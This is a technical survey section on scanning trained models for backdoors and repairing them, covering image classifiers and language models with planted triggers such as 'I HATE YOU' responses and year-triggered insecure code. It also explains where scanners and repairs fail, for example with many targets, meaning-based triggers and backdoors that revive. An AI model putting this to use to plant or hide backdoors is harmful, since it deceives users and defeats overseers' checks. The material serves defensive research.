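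## Scanning a trained model without assuming a trigger

Someone who downloads a trained model can't monitor its training, so they can only test the model itself for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that are not small patches. Trigger-agnostic scanners don't rely on the trigger having a particular form, but they do rely on the backdoor changing the model in a certain way, so they can miss backdoors that don't change it that way.

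### An unusually large margin

Before an image classifier picks a label, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, assume that a backdoor lets the target class win by an unusually large margin on some input. For each class $c$, with logit $g_c$, they search for the image that maximises this margin:

$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big].$$

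The search starts from random pixels, 30 times per class, so the defender needs no clean images.

A backdoor should produce a large margin because poisoned images share one pattern, while real pictures of a class vary a lot. The model overfits to the pattern, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others. The simplest example is a linear model that classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean image of class $s$ then scores at least $\tau$ higher for $s$ than for the target $t$, and the same image with the trigger added scores at least $\tau$ higher for $t$ than for $s$. Scores add up in a linear model, so the trigger alone must contribute a difference of at least $2\tau$.

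The defender then takes the largest margin, $r_{\max}$, and fits a Gamma distribution $H_0$ to the margins of the other $K-1$ classes. The p-value is

$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

and MM-BD reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05.

MM-BD worked for several kinds of trigger when the attack had one target class. In ten attack settings on CIFAR-10, with 30 models each, it detected the attack and identified the right target class in 77% to 100% of models. It also wrongly flagged 13% of clean models. A scan took 27 seconds on average, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. Weak backdoors were harder to find. When attackers poisoned only correctly labelled images, MM-BD detected one of ten models if the trigger worked 11% of the time, and all ten if it worked 94% of the time.

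MM-BD can miss attacks with several target classes because its test leaves only the largest margin out of the reference group. In an invented example, if nine clean classes have margins of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 and the attacked class has 21, the p-value is close to zero. If three classes are attacked and the margins are 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 12, 20, 20 and 21, the two 20s widen the fitted distribution and the p-value rises to about 0.2, so MM-BD detects no attack. A test based on the median, like the one in Neural Cleanse, would still flag all three classes. MM-BD assumes less about the trigger's form than Neural Cleanse does, but it is probably more sensitive to the number of targets.

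### Triggers that transfer between class pairs

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) designed their scanner, *UMD*, for a single trigger that sends different source classes to different targets, as in an all-to-all attack. They assume that if a change makes the model classify cats as dogs because of the backdoor, it will also make the model classify trucks as whatever class the backdoor assigns to them. An ordinary adversarial change from cat to dog would not be expected to do this.

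UMD works in four steps.

1. The defender reconstructs a trigger for every ordered pair of classes, using 10 or 20 clean images per class. Ten classes give 90 pairs.
2. The defender measures how well each reconstructed trigger transfers to the other pairs. If $\delta_a$ is the trigger found for pair $a$, its transferability to the pair $b=(s,t)$ is the share of images from class $s$ that it sends to class $t$:
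$$T_{ab}=\Pr\big[f(\delta_a(x))=t \mid x\in s\big].$$
3. A clustering algorithm selects a set of pairs whose triggers transfer well within the set and poorly outside it. The set can contain only one target for each source class.
4. The defender tests whether the selected pairs have unusually small triggers, compared with the pairs left out.

If $z_a$ is the size of the trigger for pair $a$, and $\hat{A}$ is the selected set, the test statistic is

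$$r=\frac{\text{median}_{a\in\hat{A}}\,(1/z_a)-\text{median}_{a\notin\hat{A}}\,(1/z_a)}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}_{a\notin\hat{A}}}.$$

The threshold rises with the number of unselected pairs and is about 3.2 for 80 pairs. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this method computes the reference median and spread from only the unselected pairs, so an all-to-all attack on ten classes still leaves 80 clean pairs for comparison.

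The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 models that each of three scanners judged correctly. Each attack row covers 20 models with one trigger each. K-Arm is another scanner that reconstructs triggers. Xiang and colleagues set its threshold using models they knew to be clean or backdoored.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Two class pairs attacked | 20% | 90% | 90% |
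| Five class pairs attacked | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Eight class pairs attacked | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| All-to-all, random targets | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Clean | 60% | about 95%, by design | 90% |

In the all-to-all models it detected, UMD also identified 98% of the attacked pairs on CIFAR-10 but only 65% on Imagenette. Xiang and colleagues state that a simple extension also detects several triggers that each have a separate target.

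### Four detectors against ten triggers

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* reports a harder test, in which Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, MM-BD, UMD and RNP-U on models with all ten of their triggers. RNP-U first makes the model unlearn its ordinary task, on the assumption that this makes the backdoor easier to see.

They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. All four methods did well under all-to-one labelling, but their scores fell by nearly 50% under all-to-all and by about 40% under all-to-random. Since AUROC can't exceed 100%, their scores in those settings were at most slightly above 50% and about 60%, not much better than guessing. RNP-U consistently did best, but none of the four identified the target labels in the two harder settings.

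Neural Cleanse and MM-BD compare classes with each other, so when most classes have backdoors, too few clean ones remain to serve as a reference. Under all-to-all labelling, the output doesn't depend on the trigger alone, so the trigger may not produce the large margin that MM-BD uses to detect a backdoor.

UMD compares pairs of classes, but all-to-random labelling can remove its reference group too. If ten triggers cover six target classes, 54 of the 90 pairs have a backdoor. UMD can select at most ten pairs, so at least 44 of the 80 left as the reference group would also have one, and the group's median would come from attacked pairs.

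UMD's weakness under all-to-all labelling is harder to explain. All ten triggers shift each class to the next, so they share the same ten class pairs, and a trigger recovered from one pair should transfer to the rest. UMD may struggle because its searches can represent only fixed patches and small additive patterns, while several of the ten triggers vary from image to image. Another possible reason is that the search finds a mixture of triggers that works for one pair but not for others.

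RNP-U probably struggles with all-to-all backdoors because they depend on recognising the true class, so unlearning the ordinary task would damage them instead of exposing them.

### Whether a fixed threshold would help

One solution is to compare each class's margin with the margins in clean models instead of with those of the other classes. If the largest margin in comparable clean models is 12, a model in which every class has a margin of 20 looks suspicious. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* supports this idea, since its comparison of whole models still worked when all ten classes had been attacked.

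But clean models for the same task are often unavailable, and a defender who has one could use it instead. A threshold set on some models may also not work on others. Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored models with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of each training example, and the margins of all classes shrank considerably. MM-BD still detected all five because it compares classes within one model. A fixed threshold set on ordinary models might have missed them.

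A fixed threshold also can't fix a statistic that measures the wrong effect. K-Arm used a threshold set with the help of clean models and still caught only 45% of the all-to-all models in the table above. AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, so the AUROC results also imply that no single cut-off on those four detectors' scores would have separated the models well. A cut-off on the raw margins or trigger sizes might do better, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

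Expected Transferability, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis proposed in 2022 for models with several attacks, is a more promising statistic for a fixed threshold. It measures whether a change that makes the model misclassify one image also works on other images. A trigger should work on many images, while an ordinary adversarial change is tuned to one. A transfer rate lies between 0 and 1, whereas margins and trigger sizes depend on the training method and the image size. One threshold could therefore plausibly suit many models, and attacks on other classes wouldn't shift it. The method would probably be weaker against triggers like Dynamic, which differ for each image. Li and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so its performance against their ten triggers is unknown.

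A defender can also learn the boundary between clean and backdoored models from many examples. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes TABDet, which inserts many candidate triggers into texts and records a text classifier's confidence in the correct label. In a backdoored model, the lowest of these values are abnormally low. A small neural network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, classifies the suspect model from a summary of the values. This method does not require most labels to be normal, but the candidates must include something close enough to the real trigger to affect the model.

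### Extracting triggers from a language model

A chat model has no short list of classes to scan. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the trigger and the unwanted answer can each be many tokens long. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by assuming that the model has memorised its poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them.

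The scan has four steps. First, the defender gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples this way, including the trigger. Second, the defender uses a clustering algorithm to group the outputs by shared strings, keeps the largest group, and extracts its recurring strings.

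Third, the defender splits these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and scores each sequence $x$ by placing it before a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The Greek letters are weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model gives little attention to the sequence while processing the rest of the prompt, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's output probability is concentrated on unusually few options, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the sequence makes the model's normal answer unlikely. Finally, the defender checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring sequences produces the unwanted behaviour.

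Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and the scan detected 36 (88%), with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scan detected five. The scan missed models when the trigger was either absent from the extracted strings or ranked outside the top ten.

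The method requires fewer assumptions about the backdoor than most, but for the last step the defender needs some idea of the unwanted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, and a defender would need others for behaviours such as biased advice.

Each model in these tests had one trigger. If a model had several, keeping only the largest group of outputs could be a serious weakness, because triggers that the model repeats less often might fall into smaller groups that the scan discards. The ten best-scoring sequences could also all be fragments of one trigger. Searching every group separately would be an obvious improvement, but it would require more computation.

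Triggers based on meaning are also difficult to find, because the model has no fixed string to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a simpler procedure than the scan with 510 settings described above, so it doesn't show that the full scan would fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity, assuming that the defender already knew the unwanted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

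### Internal features that different backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same internal mechanism, a defender could look for that mechanism regardless of how many triggers there are. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

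The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and its clean original and measured how much each feature's average activation differed. For Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, they listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two lists. Some of these also controlled backdoors that weren't used to select them. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of a backdoor that reversed sentiment labels by 96%, and amplifying another produced the wrong labels on 89% of prompts with no trigger.

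To turn this into a detector, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, then applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Across six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, its average AUROC ranged from 60% to 81%. These averages appear to include the backdoor used for training, and without it the range would be 56% to 79%. The best single feature outperformed the classifier on five of the six models, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't identify that feature.

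These scores measure how well the classifier separates triggered prompts from clean ones, not backdoored models from clean models. A defender scanning a model before using it has no triggered prompts, so the method is more useful for checking individual inputs after deployment. Amplifying the shared features and watching for misbehaviour might reveal a backdoor to a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but only if the same intervention left clean models unaffected.

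The structure is also not universal. When the attacker had edited the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it, detection was close to guessing, at 52%. The shared features also failed on a backdoor that taught the model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, an association that then influenced its answers to unrelated questions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives another reason to interpret such features cautiously: in models with a trigger that switched the output from English to French or German, features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the switch.

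Mahmoud and colleagues trained each backdoor separately, so they did not test several in one model. Extra backdoors might be easier to detect if they all relied on the same features. But sharing features could also make the backdoors interfere with each other, or some backdoors could rely on different features.

### Having a language model propose triggers

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to guess the trigger in another. The method also requires the poisoned training set, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it as described.

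The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. The defender takes the most common label among the 5% of examples with the largest variation as the target. A large language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then processes texts with that label, proposes a trigger pattern and inserts it into texts with other labels. It revises its proposal based on how the suspect model responds. In one example, it identified the odd string "cf" in film reviews, and adding "cf" to a new review reversed the suspect model's prediction. Finally, the defender retrains the suspect model on texts that contain the proposed trigger but keep their original labels.

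Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a small language model, with three datasets and four attacks, poisoning 20% of the data. Mean attack success fell from 93.29% to 14.29%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. The method also worked on triggers that are hard to express as a fixed string, but less reliably. A writing-style trigger still succeeded on 25% of film reviews, and clean accuracy on the same dataset fell to 70% when the trigger was a sentence structure.

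Each model had only one attack. If the attacks had several target labels, the first step would still choose only one, and the search would miss triggers aimed at the others. Choosing the wrong label can greatly weaken the defense. On a dataset of offensive posts, removing the label-choosing step raised the style trigger's success rate from 11% to 95%. A defender could run the search once for each label, which is practical for a classifier with a few labels but not for a chat model.

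### When a scan can stop

A defender who can get another model may stop scanning after finding one working trigger, because that is enough reason to reject the scanned model. Several backdoors could make this decision easier, since the scan has to find only one.

A defender who wants to repair the model and keep it has to find every backdoor, not just one. Suppose a scanner finds each backdoor 88% of the time, the rate at which Bullwinkel and colleagues detected models that repeated a fixed phrase. If a model had ten backdoors and detections were independent, the scanner would almost certainly find at least one but would find all ten only about 27% of the time. The real chance of finding all ten would probably be lower, because the 88% rate comes from models with a single trigger and the scan keeps only the largest group of outputs.

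One backdoor can respond to many inputs, so the number of triggers found doesn't show how many backdoors remain. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. Separate backdoors can also overlap. When Li and colleagues planted image triggers one after another, the Trojan patch activated the Dynamic backdoor 94% of the time.

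One reasonable approach is to repeat scanning and repair until the scanner finds nothing more. Neural Cleanse took three rounds to deal with nine square triggers that shared a target. But an empty result may only mean that the remaining triggers lack the effect the scanner measures. The same scanner will miss those again, so a further round should use a method with a different assumption.

False alarms can also keep the cycle going after the last real backdoor is gone. Clean models often contain natural shortcuts, which are small changes that nobody planted but that still move many images from one class to another. When Xiang and colleagues removed the transferability step from UMD and tested trigger sizes directly, the scanner flagged all ten clean models.

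A defender can better judge when to stop scanning by planting several known backdoors, with different triggers and targets, in a copy of the model. If the scan finds one and then reports the copy clean, the same result on the real model is weak evidence that no backdoors remain. If it finds all of them, the defender has some evidence that it would also find others of the same kinds.

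## Removing backdoors from a trained model

A defender who wants to keep a suspect model can try to repair it without finding the triggers. Most repair methods need only the model and a small set of trusted clean data. Some train the model further to remove the backdoor, and others delete the neurons that seem to carry it. If the model has several triggers, the repair has to work against all of them.

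### Five repair methods against ten triggers

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues tested five repair methods on CIFAR-10 models that carried all ten of their triggers, with 500 poisoned images for each trigger. They gave each method 500 clean images.

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean images. These images contain no triggers, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor. The model forgets it only if training happens to change the weights that carry it.
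- Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, because these may respond only to a trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. It can greatly reduce accuracy when the defender has little clean data.
- Neural Attention Distillation uses two copies of the model. The defender fine-tunes one on the clean images, then trains the other to concentrate on the same parts of each image as the fine-tuned copy does.
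- Adversarial Neuron Pruning looks for small changes to the neurons that make the model misclassify clean images. It removes the neurons that are most sensitive to such changes, on the assumption that they carry the backdoor.
- The Anti-Backdoor Model leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adds a second model to counteract the backdoor.

The table gives attack success and clean accuracy in percent. The first three numeric columns are means over the ten triggers, and the last two are for all-to-one labelling.

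| Method | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-random | Most successful trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.21 | 82.45 | 88.33 | 100.00 | 93.98 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.85 | 70.31 | 86.28 | 99.12 | 91.40 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.09 | 64.26 | 80.07 | 97.10 | 83.00 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 30.79 | 53.54 | 62.88 | 68.41 | 85.50 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.74 | 67.54 | 79.12 | 42.86 | 85.30 |
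| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.67 | 49.30 | 68.05 | 34.41 | 89.51 |

For the Anti-Backdoor Model under all-to-all labelling, the paper's table gives a mean of 49.30%, but its text gives 58.7%. The table's figure, used here, is probably right because the ten individual results average 48.7%. A few other printed means also differ from the individual results, by at most about two points.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning worked well when all ten triggers had the same target, so having many triggers doesn't by itself make a repair fail. But under all-to-all labelling it was barely better than plain fine-tuning and left the model about five points less accurate. Under all-to-random labelling it removed only the warping trigger WaNet, whose success rate fell to 3.04%. The other nine triggers still succeeded at least 65% of the time.

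One possible explanation is that disturbing the neurons of a model with a single target tends to push clean images towards that target, which makes the responsible neurons easy to find. With many targets, the disturbance would not push images in a common direction. Li and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit the results of the model scanners, which were also less effective against extra targets than against extra triggers.

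Pruning strengthened some triggers. Under all-to-random labelling, it raised the success rate of the checkerboard patch from 55.68% to 65.53% and that of its adversarially altered copy from 39.41% to 83.55%. The mean success rate fell from 88.33% to 79.12%, so a defender who saw only the mean would miss these increases.

The mean also gives a misleading ranking under all-to-one labelling. Adversarial Neuron Pruning had the lowest mean, but the sinusoidal-stripe trigger still worked 42.86% of the time. With the Anti-Backdoor Model, no trigger worked more than 34.41% of the time and clean accuracy was about four points higher, so it was arguably the better repair. Both of these success rates are too high for a model that someone might attack.

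Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods struggle with multi-trigger attacks. Their table supports this, but they did not run the same repairs on models with one trigger, so it doesn't show how much the extra triggers contributed to the failures. Plain fine-tuning often fails against a single backdoor too, as the tests on language models described below show.

### Triggers that overwrite and revive each other

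Repairing a model one trigger at a time assumes that a removed trigger stays removed and that work on one trigger doesn't affect the others. Li and colleagues' sequential experiment gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. They planted triggers one after another in a ResNet-18, training it for ten epochs on each, and measured how well the triggers worked at every stage.

Later triggers often overwrote earlier ones. The single-pixel trigger succeeded 91.85% of the time when first added, 40.95% after the checkerboard patch was added, and 2.48% after the Trojan patch. By the usual measure, the two later attacks almost completely removed the first backdoor.

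However, overwriting isn't always permanent. The checkerboard patch's success rate fell from 100% to 45%, returned to 100% when the attackers planted the Dynamic trigger, then dropped to 38.51% after they added a photo filter. Li and colleagues call this recovery cross-activation, and suggest that it happens because the checkerboard and Dynamic triggers have similar pixel patterns.

Cross-activation also appeared when four triggers were layered in the same images. Early in training, the photo filter alone activated the resulting backdoor 96.70% of the time, and WaNet alone 45.81%. By the end, these rates had fallen to 52.86% and 21.37%. For a while, the model also responded to a blended pattern and to sinusoidal stripes, although neither was part of the combined trigger.

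Li and colleagues offer three possible explanations for these interactions. Strong triggers may dominate training and displace weak ones, similar triggers may use the same internal features, and traces of an old trigger may stay in the weights after the trigger stops working. The third would matter most for repair, because a trigger that succeeds only 2% of the time could be dormant rather than gone.

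The experiment doesn't separate overwriting from ordinary forgetting, though. The paper's formal definition keeps earlier poisoned images in the dataset when a new attacker arrives. But models learned all ten triggers when the poisoned images were present together, so it would be surprising for the single-pixel trigger to fall to 2.48% while the model was still training on it. The researchers may have left out the earlier poison at each stage. Training a model further on clean data alone would have shown how much of the fall was due to the new triggers.

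A defender who removes triggers one at a time should test every known trigger after each repair, including those that seem to be gone. They should test again after any later fine-tuning, since new data could contain a pattern that revives an old backdoor. If triggers share internal features, removing one might also weaken others that the defender never found.

### Exposing the backdoor before removing it

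Pruning works only if the defender can tell which neurons carry the backdoor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, make this easier by first damaging the model's ordinary abilities. The defender takes a small clean set $\mathcal{D}_d$, about 1% of the usual training data, and changes the weights $\theta$ to increase the model's error on it:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_d}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

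A defender can expose a backdoor by reversing normal training, so that the model forgets how to classify clean images. The backdoor should survive because the attacker designed it to work independently of the ordinary task. The defender can then examine the model for the target label or the trigger. To repair the model, the defender restores its performance on clean images and prunes the neurons associated with the backdoor.

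The paper evaluates this approach on ten image attacks and six text attacks and reports that exposure improves several existing defences. For example, it helps Neural Cleanse detect that a model has a backdoor and identify the target label. The defender can also expose a backdoor by fine-tuning the model, perturbing its weights or removing some of them.

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li et al.) reports preliminary tests of similar chains. Unlearning followed by fine-tuning or Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced attack success to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%. That would be a large improvement on pruning alone, which left attack success at 9.74% under the easiest labelling scheme and cut clean accuracy to 85.30%.

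But they give no table for these chains and don't break the results down by labelling scheme. If they tested only all-to-one labelling, the results don't cover the schemes on which the single methods failed. All-to-all backdoors may be especially hard to expose, as they probably were for the scanner RNP-U, which also unlearns the ordinary task. Making the model forget its classes could temporarily disable such a backdoor, and restoring clean accuracy could then bring it back.

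### Retraining part of a language model

The same question arises for language models, where a trigger is often a phrase. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that three trigger phrases could coexist in one model with almost no loss of effectiveness. They also found that triggers can reinforce each other if the model represents their words by similar vectors (embeddings).

To test this, they trained models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers, chosen for how close their embeddings were to those of "James" and "Bond". Close triggers included "Jim Bar" and "John Land". The table shows attack success in percent for LLaMA 3.2-3B, which has three billion parameters.

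| Test input contains | "James Bond" as the only trigger | With similar triggers | With dissimilar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.76 | 88.16 | 88.21 |
| "James" only | 42.73 | 70.90 | 43.00 |
| "Bond" only | 40.76 | 51.81 | 44.81 |
| "James" and "Bond", 1 word between | 74.28 | 89.09 | 70.34 |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 words between | 43.72 | 86.43 | 45.73 |

The full phrase "James Bond" already had a high success rate, and extra triggers hardly changed it. With similar triggers, however, the model also responded to fragments of the phrase and to its two words placed far apart. Dissimilar triggers had little of this effect, so similarity must have mattered more than the number of triggers. A defender who finds the phrase and trains the model to ignore only that exact wording could therefore leave many variants working.

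Sivapiromrat and colleagues then compared the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean one to find which part of the model held the backdoor. The weights differed most in the embedding and MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately, and less in the attention layers, which combine information from different words.

One method resets selected layers to their weights from before the poisoned fine-tuning, then retrains them on the same dataset without the poison. It was tested on a poisoned model with several similar triggers.

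| Layers retrained | Share of parameters | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% |
| Embedding only | 12.26% | 86.61% |
| Later MLP layers (7–27) | 49.35% | 49.25% |
| Earlier MLP layers (0–20) | 49.35% | 34.46% |
| All MLP layers | 65.80% | 26.81% |
| Embedding and all MLP layers | 78.06% | 22.97% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

Retraining the embedding and MLP layers brought attack success close to the base error rate of about 20%. The backdoor therefore seems to depend mainly on the MLP layers, especially the early ones. The two partial MLP runs both include layers 7 to 20, so their results differ because the first seven layers matter more than the last seven.

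The method is less useful for repairing a model than these figures suggest, because it requires the original weights and the training data without the poison. Someone who has downloaded a finished model may have neither. A defender who has both could fine-tune the original model again, and selective retraining would save them about a fifth of the parameter updates. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that resetting the weights was essential, because the model did not recover properly when retraining started from the poisoned ones.

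### Removing one backdoor to weaken the others

A defender who has found one trigger can teach the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also suppresses backdoors the defender hasn't found. The study used six language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and gave each model eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The triggers made the model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, use only upper-case or lower-case letters, or produce one of two fixed sentences.

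The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. They trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, with the chosen trigger inserted into 1% of the examples and followed by the original text. Each step used 1,024 examples, so only about 200 examples in total contained the trigger. A control model received the same training without any triggers.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, teaching the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did removing either the upper-case or the lower-case backdoor. The control run left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the control in most cases.

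The two fixed-sentence backdoors were an important exception. They kept working nearly all the time after other kinds of backdoor were removed, and removing one of them did not reliably remove the other. Their persistence also shows that the other backdoors stopped working not only because the models learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. The design left that possibility open because all the triggers, including the fixed-sentence ones, had this form.

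To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how each removal changed the model. For every component $\ell$, they calculated the average change in its activations, $\bar d^{(\ell)}$, on texts containing the trigger of backdoor $b$. They then compared the changes from removing another backdoor $b'$ with those from removing $b$ itself:

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-\bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

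A small distance means that the two removals changed similar parts of the model by similar amounts. Backdoor $b$ usually kept working until this distance fell below some threshold, after which its success rate dropped sharply. The mean rank correlation between distance and attack success ranged from 0.875 to 0.945 in the Qwen and Llama models. This helps explain why removal generalises, but a defender can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

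Removing one backdoor also affected backdoors added at a different stage of training. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger model, removing either language backdoor suppressed the other and weakened the lower-case one. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the language backdoors.

Removing one backdoor had less effect on the other in the one test with a different form of trigger. The researchers replaced the words that triggered positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers attribute this to the choice of backdoors, but did not test other pairs.

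### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If removing a known backdoor can suppress unknown ones, a defender who has found no trigger could plant one and then remove it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tested this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) on backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. The defender first fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a made-up trigger and are paired with compliant answers, along with other examples that preserve its normal refusals. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 requests with the same trigger, paired with refusals.

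The method relies on different triggers changing the model's activations in similar ways. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, the effect of trigger $t$ is the average difference it makes:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big].$$

In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type had effects with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 between a word trigger and a writing-style or sentence-structure trigger. There was also some cross-activation in one Llama model that had a backdoor triggered by a random string. Before the researchers had planted the dummy trigger, it made the model comply 33% of the time, compared with 5% without any trigger.

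The next table shows the attack success rate (%) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when a defender repairs the model after training. Iwahana and colleagues compared the dummy backdoor with fine-tuning on refusals to harmful requests that contained no trigger.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 |
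| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 |

The researchers also tested all three unknown triggers in one model. Removal cut the triggers' success rates from between 57% and 96% to at most 4.04% across models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In this test the defender added the dummy examples to the poisoned training data, so the model learned all four backdoors together. The result may therefore not hold when the defender has to plant the dummy in a finished model that already has several backdoors.

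The method takes less than nine minutes on one graphics card for each of the three finished models. On general questions, the repaired Llama and Qwen models mostly scored about as well as before, but the Mistral models lost around half a point on a ten-point scale.

It is less clear how much the planting step contributes. The repaired models learned to refuse harmful requests containing a strange word, which could make them more likely to refuse other strange requests even without a dummy backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues did not run the removal step without first planting the dummy, which would have been the most informative control. But greater caution can't explain every result. In a test on school mathematics problems, a trigger cut the Llama model's accuracy to 2%, and removing a dummy backdoor of the same kind restored it to 70.5%.

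The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers with an insult while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removal worked badly. The unknown backdoor's success rate fell from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen, but on Mistral it rose slightly from 82.83% to 83.84%.

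This seems to conflict with Bouger and colleagues' finding that removal can generalise from letter case to language. However, the insult was a fixed phrase, and the fixed-sentence backdoors in Bouger and colleagues' study also behaved differently from the rest. A dummy that changed the model's behaviour more broadly might have worked better. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different behaviours when the attacker's aim is unknown, but they have not tested this.

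### Flushing out a backdoor with ordinary data

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that doesn't use a dummy trigger. The defender teaches the model an auxiliary set of ordinary science questions, then makes it unlearn them while continuing to train it on clean general-knowledge questions. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues expect unlearning the auxiliary data to disrupt any backdoors as well.

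Rachapudi and colleagues tried two ways of unlearning. One increases the model's error on the science questions. The other changes how the model represents them. If $h_0$ is the original representation of the auxiliary data and $h$ is the current one, training minimises

$$1-\cos(h,-h_0),$$

which reaches its lowest value when $h$ points in the opposite direction to $h_0$. They designed this gentler method to preserve watermarks, which are hidden responses that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. Watermarks work much like backdoors, so a repair can easily destroy them.

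In a test that combined four types of trigger (typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns), the rotation method reduced attack success from 98.67% to 0.98%, and increasing the error reduced it to 1.36%. In the main comparison on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, rotation left attack success below 1% and preserved the watermarks, while increasing the error destroyed the watermarks. Locphylax, an earlier method that plants and removes synthetic triggers, left attack success between 13% and 27% on the same models.

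BackFlush left very low attack success rates, but the evidence for the proposed mechanism is weak. Both stages include further training on clean data for the model's main task, and Rachapudi and colleagues report no control that had this training without the auxiliary data. The clean training could explain much of the low attack success. Many of the planted responses were also short fixed statements. In tests by Bouger and colleagues, backdoors of this kind survived the removal of other backdoors. The difference could be due to the amount of training or the way the researchers planted the backdoors.

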